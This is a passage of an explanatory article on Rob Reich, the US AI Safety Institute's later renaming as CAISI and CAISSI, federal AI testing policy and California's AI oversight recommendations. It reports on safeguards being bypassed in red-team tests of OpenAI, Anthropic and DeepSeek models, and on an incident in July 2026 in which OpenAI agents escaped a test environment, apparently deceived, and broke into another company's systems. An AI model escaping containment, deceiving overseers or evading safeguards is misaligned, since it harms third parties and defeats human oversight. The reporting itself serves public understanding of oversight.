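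The Federal Reserve has protections that the institute lacked. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and it funds itself from its own income. The institute had no founding law or secure funding, and its first director had come straight from the White House. Reich was describing what such a body ought to be, and the institute would have needed an act of Congress to come close to that.

An audience member asked how Western institutes should deal with Chinese laboratories, and whether Western governments should seek early access to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reich spoke about the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China, and stressed that he was giving his own views. He did not answer the question about DeepSeek.

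Reich said the network could rest on democracy and human rights, with like-minded allies working together and leaving China out. Alternatively, it could rest on the science of AI safety and the norms of open science. Members would then share their best tests with any government body that wished to join, because every country has an interest in averting the gravest risks. He mentioned a third possibility, "deliberate strategic ambiguity", in which the members would commit to neither principle and put off the decision.

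Reich saw good arguments both for and against letting China in. His belief in insulated science points towards including it, but he did not say so. The case of He Jiankui gives some support to inclusion. He Jiankui had trained at Stanford and taken part in international science, and Chinese scientists joined everyone else in condemning him, which suggests that scientists who work together can come to share norms across borders. Another questioner feared that leaving China out would produce two separate systems of standards and something like an arms race. Reich said he had nothing especially new to offer on that, but that if governments could not provide a place for scientists to talk, people outside government had to. He was by then affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which was running "track two" dialogues on AI, meaning talks outside official diplomacy.

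The case against including China is stronger than Reich made it sound, because the institutes' tests and findings can be dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack contains realistic attacks, and a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do the same. Governments could share their methods and withhold the dangerous details, but they would still have to trust one another to some extent. Reich wanted the institute to practise open science and concentrate on national security, but he did not say how it should choose when the two conflict.

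### How existential risk became a security matter

A listener named Aaron asked online whether Reich had concerns about treating AI safety as a matter of national security. Reich replied that from about 2014 to 2016, AI safety was mainly a concern of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded much of the work. The effective altruists talked about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, and he thought they were not very astute politically. Then they began to speak of "catastrophic risk" instead, and someone, perhaps people connected with the non-profit CivAI, built a demonstration of how AI could help with biological weapons. Reich said this worked. Security officials who would have ignored thought experiments about human extinction paid attention to the demonstration, and policy work has tended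 to follow the same path since.

He said he was describing what he thought had happened, not endorsing it. He could not name anyone who had carried out such a strategy. He knew many of the people involved because he had sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when Open Philanthropy grew out of it. He admitted to a "love-hate relationship" with effective altruists, whom he found overconfident. His account is plausible, but he may overstate the effect of the rebranding. Officials had worried about biological weapons long before anyone showed them a demonstration, and the models were getting better at biology.

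Aaron had no alternative he liked. He thought "AI ethics" was potentially broader but politically less stable. Still, he objected that a security framing seemed worse for things like users' privacy and fitted poorly with the kind of professional norms doctors and lawyers have. He added that engineers are probably a closer model for computer scientists, and that they lean much more towards defence. Reich said "Yup" and took the next question.

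The objection applies to his own programme, and he could have said more about it. The norms he proposed in 2022 included limits on collecting personal data without consent and on facial recognition in public, as well as checks for harm to marginalised groups. Unlike doctors, who owe their first duty to the patient, security agencies owe theirs to the country, and they may want the surveillance tools that a code of ethics would restrict. A profession that learned its responsibilities mainly from security testing would learn to watch for terrorists and hackers, but perhaps learn little about the people whose data it uses.

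The best defence of the security framing is that a small office cannot test for everything, and governments of either party want to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says the federal government should "obviously" be building expertise in such dangers, including the possible release of a dangerous Chinese model. Other agencies could handle privacy and discrimination, as Reich had suggested in 2022, but this division works only if they actually do.

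### What Reich expected in March 2025

Reich called the lag of law behind technology "a feature, not a bug" of democracy, because governments should not regulate a technology before it has matured and spread. He thought that policy then changes either gradually or in a rush after a disaster, as when Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. "It's perverse to wish for a catastrophe, but nevertheless, we await one," he said. He urged AI safety researchers to have far-reaching laws drafted and ready for several kinds of disaster, since far fewer people were working on that than on gradual reform.

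He was sure that the new administration would speed up the military use of AI. His other expectations were more tentative:

- **Companies would keep cooperating.** He thought the voluntary framework served their interests as well as it had in 2023.
- **The Trump administration would value security testing.** He wanted to think that it cared as much as its predecessor about biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks. He took it as a good sign that nobody had deliberately cut the institute, but he regarded the administration's wider AI policy as an open question.
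- **The UK's change of name was only branding.** Britain's AI Safety Institute had just become the AI Security Institute, and he could see nothing deeper in it. He had his "fingers crossed" that both institutes and the international network would carry on much as before.
- **Staff cuts might damage the institute by accident.** The administration was dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, across the government. The institute had done most of its hiring in the past year.
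- **Policy would change in small steps or after a catastrophe.** He was cautiously optimistic about the small steps, and thought the country was in the second or third year of a decade in which they were possible.

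## What became of the institute and of Reich's expectations, 2025 to December 2026

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, three days after Reich left. The order had not created the institute, so revoking it did not close the institute. But the revocation ended the companies' duty to report on their largest training runs and cancelled the tasks and deadlines that had filled much of the institute's first year. The institute now depended on its voluntary agreements with companies and on the plans of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

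Kelly's departure in early February left the institute without a director. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Reich feared that such cuts "may unintentionally disembowel the Safety Institute", but it was still testing models that summer.

The institute's purpose was already changing. WIRED reported on 14 March, two or three days after Reich's talk, that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a new research agreement. It no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness, and asked members to work on reducing "ideological bias". Reich had told his audience that he could see no deliberate decision to cut the institute. That was still true, but officials could keep the institute open and change its work.

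### A new name and a different mission

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his statement he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. Most of the tasks he listed were familiar. CAISI would write guidelines with the rest of NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

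The tests changed relatively little, but the emphasis on international competition was new. Lutnick wanted CAISI to compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and to look for backdoors and covert influence in foreign models. He also wanted it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. He made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and did not mention civil society, which had been Reich's official responsibility. He did not mention bias or discrimination either, but the institute had already left those out of its draft guidance in July 2024.

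The 2024 company agreements continued after the renaming. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that American and British government testers had found ways around its safeguards, and that one of these findings led it to restructure the safeguards. These reports are better evidence for Reich's approach than the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the companies described what they changed as a result. But the companies chose what to disclose, so the public heard about problems they had already fixed.

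CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek at the end of September. It found that they performed worse than the American models and were far easier to misuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test the models, because anyone can download their weights. Lutnick presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well be sound, but CAISI's new mission also called for this kind of result.

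The international network also survived. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The new name better fits the scientific network that Reich described in his talk, but the renaming did not settle his question about China.

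### No permanent director and no published results

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026 carried by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been advising the deputy commerce secretary. Fall resigned in July after about three months.

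A department official said that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That makes the resignation look less like a protest, but it also means that the government had no long-term director in mind when it appointed him. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. NIST had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026). Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks, but they had not done so by early November, so Raman was still running both the centre and NIST.

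Meanwhile the White House was drawing up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential in early August. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework that month but still had not published it on 10 September. The framework covers tests before deployment and the centre has a role in it, so the government had not abandoned the work Reich thought most important. But outsiders could not check what companies had agreed to, which risks the tests covered or what would happen after a bad result.

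The centre had also suddenly stopped publishing its own findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reported. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, the same amount Congress had allowed for the institute in 2024 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

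By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI and does not mean that the centre works only on systems more capable than people. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions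 on AI.

The Associated Press account in November was less definite about the arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the reporting line to the White House was informal and recent. CAISSI formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

Some technical work still reached the public through Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. In late October it released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. DualChem was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and the institute had announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, while the best got about 67 per cent. Models often answered even when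 they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the test data private so that developers could not train their models on it.

### How Reich's expectations held up

Reich was right that companies would keep cooperating. OpenAI lobbied for a stronger centre, and in September 2026 Trump got the leading developers to agree to a new voluntary safety pact, under which they were to do "tremendous self-policing". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The companies also set dates in January for standards on controlling their models and for board reviews.

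His explanation looks weaker than the prediction. He argued that a government test lets companies say someone else has checked their work, but the pact gives them an easier way to say so, by hiring the auditor themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An outside auditor might still be rigorous, particularly if it can publish its findings, but it would have a reason to avoid upsetting its client. By November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies kept their promises.

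Reich also expected the administration to value security testing, and it did keep such tests in CAISI's mission and give the centre a part in the 2026 framework. But he seems to have assumed that an administration worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks would also support the office that tests for them. It left that office with a flat budget and, for much of 2026, no permanent head, while the models were becoming far more capable. The White House might answer that it was bringing the work closer to the president because it had become so important. The coming budget and the choice of a director would help test that claim.

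The staff cuts of 2025 did less harm than Reich feared. He had worried mainly about careless cuts by people who did not know what the institute did, but later damage to the centre came partly from deliberate decisions, including the firing of a director. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much expertise the centre has lost, because the Associated Press mentioned departures without giving a number and the centre no longer publishes its research.

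Reich hoped that the American and British institutes and the network would carry on much as before, but the American one did not. Britain's institute kept its testing role and had a far larger budget, so he was mostly right that its new name meant no great change. However, when the British government announced the name, it also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which went a little beyond branding. The network still exists, and outsiders could tell whether it does much if they could examine joint tests.

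Reich was most confident that the military would adopt AI faster, and it did. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, 20 times the centre's annual budget.

Reich's last prediction was that policy would move in small steps or lurch forward after a disaster. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident was serious but far smaller than the attacks of 11 September, the example he gave in 2025. Within about two months Trump had his pact and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had issued an executive order on AI. Alarming incidents can apparently speed up policy without mass casualties, which is a more hopeful pattern than either he described. However, Reich was talking about laws, and the federal response has so far consisted of promises.

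### Can a scientific body report to the White House?

In 2025 Reich wanted an unambiguously public institution that "wasn't an instrument of partisan politics". Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press they fear the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, though nobody in that report said this had happened. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

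The law never made the institute politically independent. It belonged to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet, and the next administration could change its mission with a press statement. Moving three officials a few streets away removes a layer of management between the testers and the people who have to defend the administration's AI policy, which may make it easier for those people to suppress an awkward result.

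The end of publication probably matters more than the reporting line. The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency also sits inside a department run by a political appointee, but it sets national standards and publishes its crash data, so anyone who suspects it of favouring a carmaker can check the results. When CAISI does not publish its findings, outsiders have to trust both its scientists and the officials who read their work.

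There is a case for some secrecy, since a president may need frank advice about a dangerous model before its developer has fixed it. But the institute's 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that testers can publish scores, methods and warnings without disclosing every attack. Secrecy also increases the risk of false certification that worried Reich, because a company can mention an unpublished government test and leave the public to guess what the testers concluded.

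### Reich's later statements on testing

Reich returned to these subjects in public in September 2026, at a Stanford discussion prompted by the July incident. He was more worried by what looked, in outside investigators' reports, like deliberate deception than by the coordination among the agents, which many people had found most disturbing, according to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*. Because no mature science can yet explain how frontier models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern." His diagnosis had barely changed since April 2024. The panel's proposed remedies included independent testing and more transparency.

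In an October interview, Reich said that a test environment no agent could escape would be a "band-aid" (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*). He preferred to speed up the measurement of AI and give policymakers better tools for understanding it. Better measurement would help them decide which models need the strictest containment. But testers still need somewhere secure to measure a dangerous model, and the July agents escaped from a testing environment.

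He also called the states "laboratories of democracy", where governments can try different policies. This was a shift for Reich, who had gone to Washington to find out what the federal government could do. California is unusual among the states because several of the leading developers are based there and its rules could affect models that people use everywhere. A state can require audits and shutdown plans, but it has less access than the federal government to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

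Reich did not address CAISI's troubles in his statements to Pinney or to the governor's office. The published descriptions of two podcast interviews do not mention CAISI either. On Pretrained he gave an insider's account of setting up the institute from a team of five. In *Democracy, Governance and the AI Frontier*, a conversation with Var Shankar, he discussed federal and state governance, civil society's role in technical standards, and what a "mature ecosystem" of independent evaluators would look like.

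### Advising California

On 23 September 2026, Newsom named Reich as one of four experts advising on his AI executive order. The others were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. They were to consider, among other things, whether independent outsiders should work inside frontier companies to verify the companies' safety plans and assess their tests. In the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Reich said he wanted to establish "robust frameworks of independent assessment and oversight of AI systems".

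The state published its recommendations on 18 November. The California Government Operations Agency, rather than Reich's group, wrote the report, consulting the four experts and the state's emergency services office, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It also proposed wider incident reporting and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

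Two laws that Newsom had recently signed provide some of the rules needed. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Such rules address the weakness in Trump's pact, because an auditor paid by a developer would at least have to meet a standard that the developer did not write. They would also cover more than the institute's tests, which usually began when a model was nearly ready for release.

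Reich publicly supported the effort without endorsing each proposal. He said that a frontier developer's cafeteria faces more oversight than its AI models, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He added that it was time to govern the technology in a way that builds public trust and supports responsible innovation. His earlier statements fit well with the proposals for independent testing but do not show whether he favoured the shutdown power or the cap on self-improving AI.

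The recommendations would require companies to do much of what the institute could only ask of them. Reich had defended the voluntary framework as recently as March 2025, but in 2022 he had thought that developers should have to audit their systems, so this was partly a return to an older view. The proposals still need the legislature's approval. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises" and has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January 2027.
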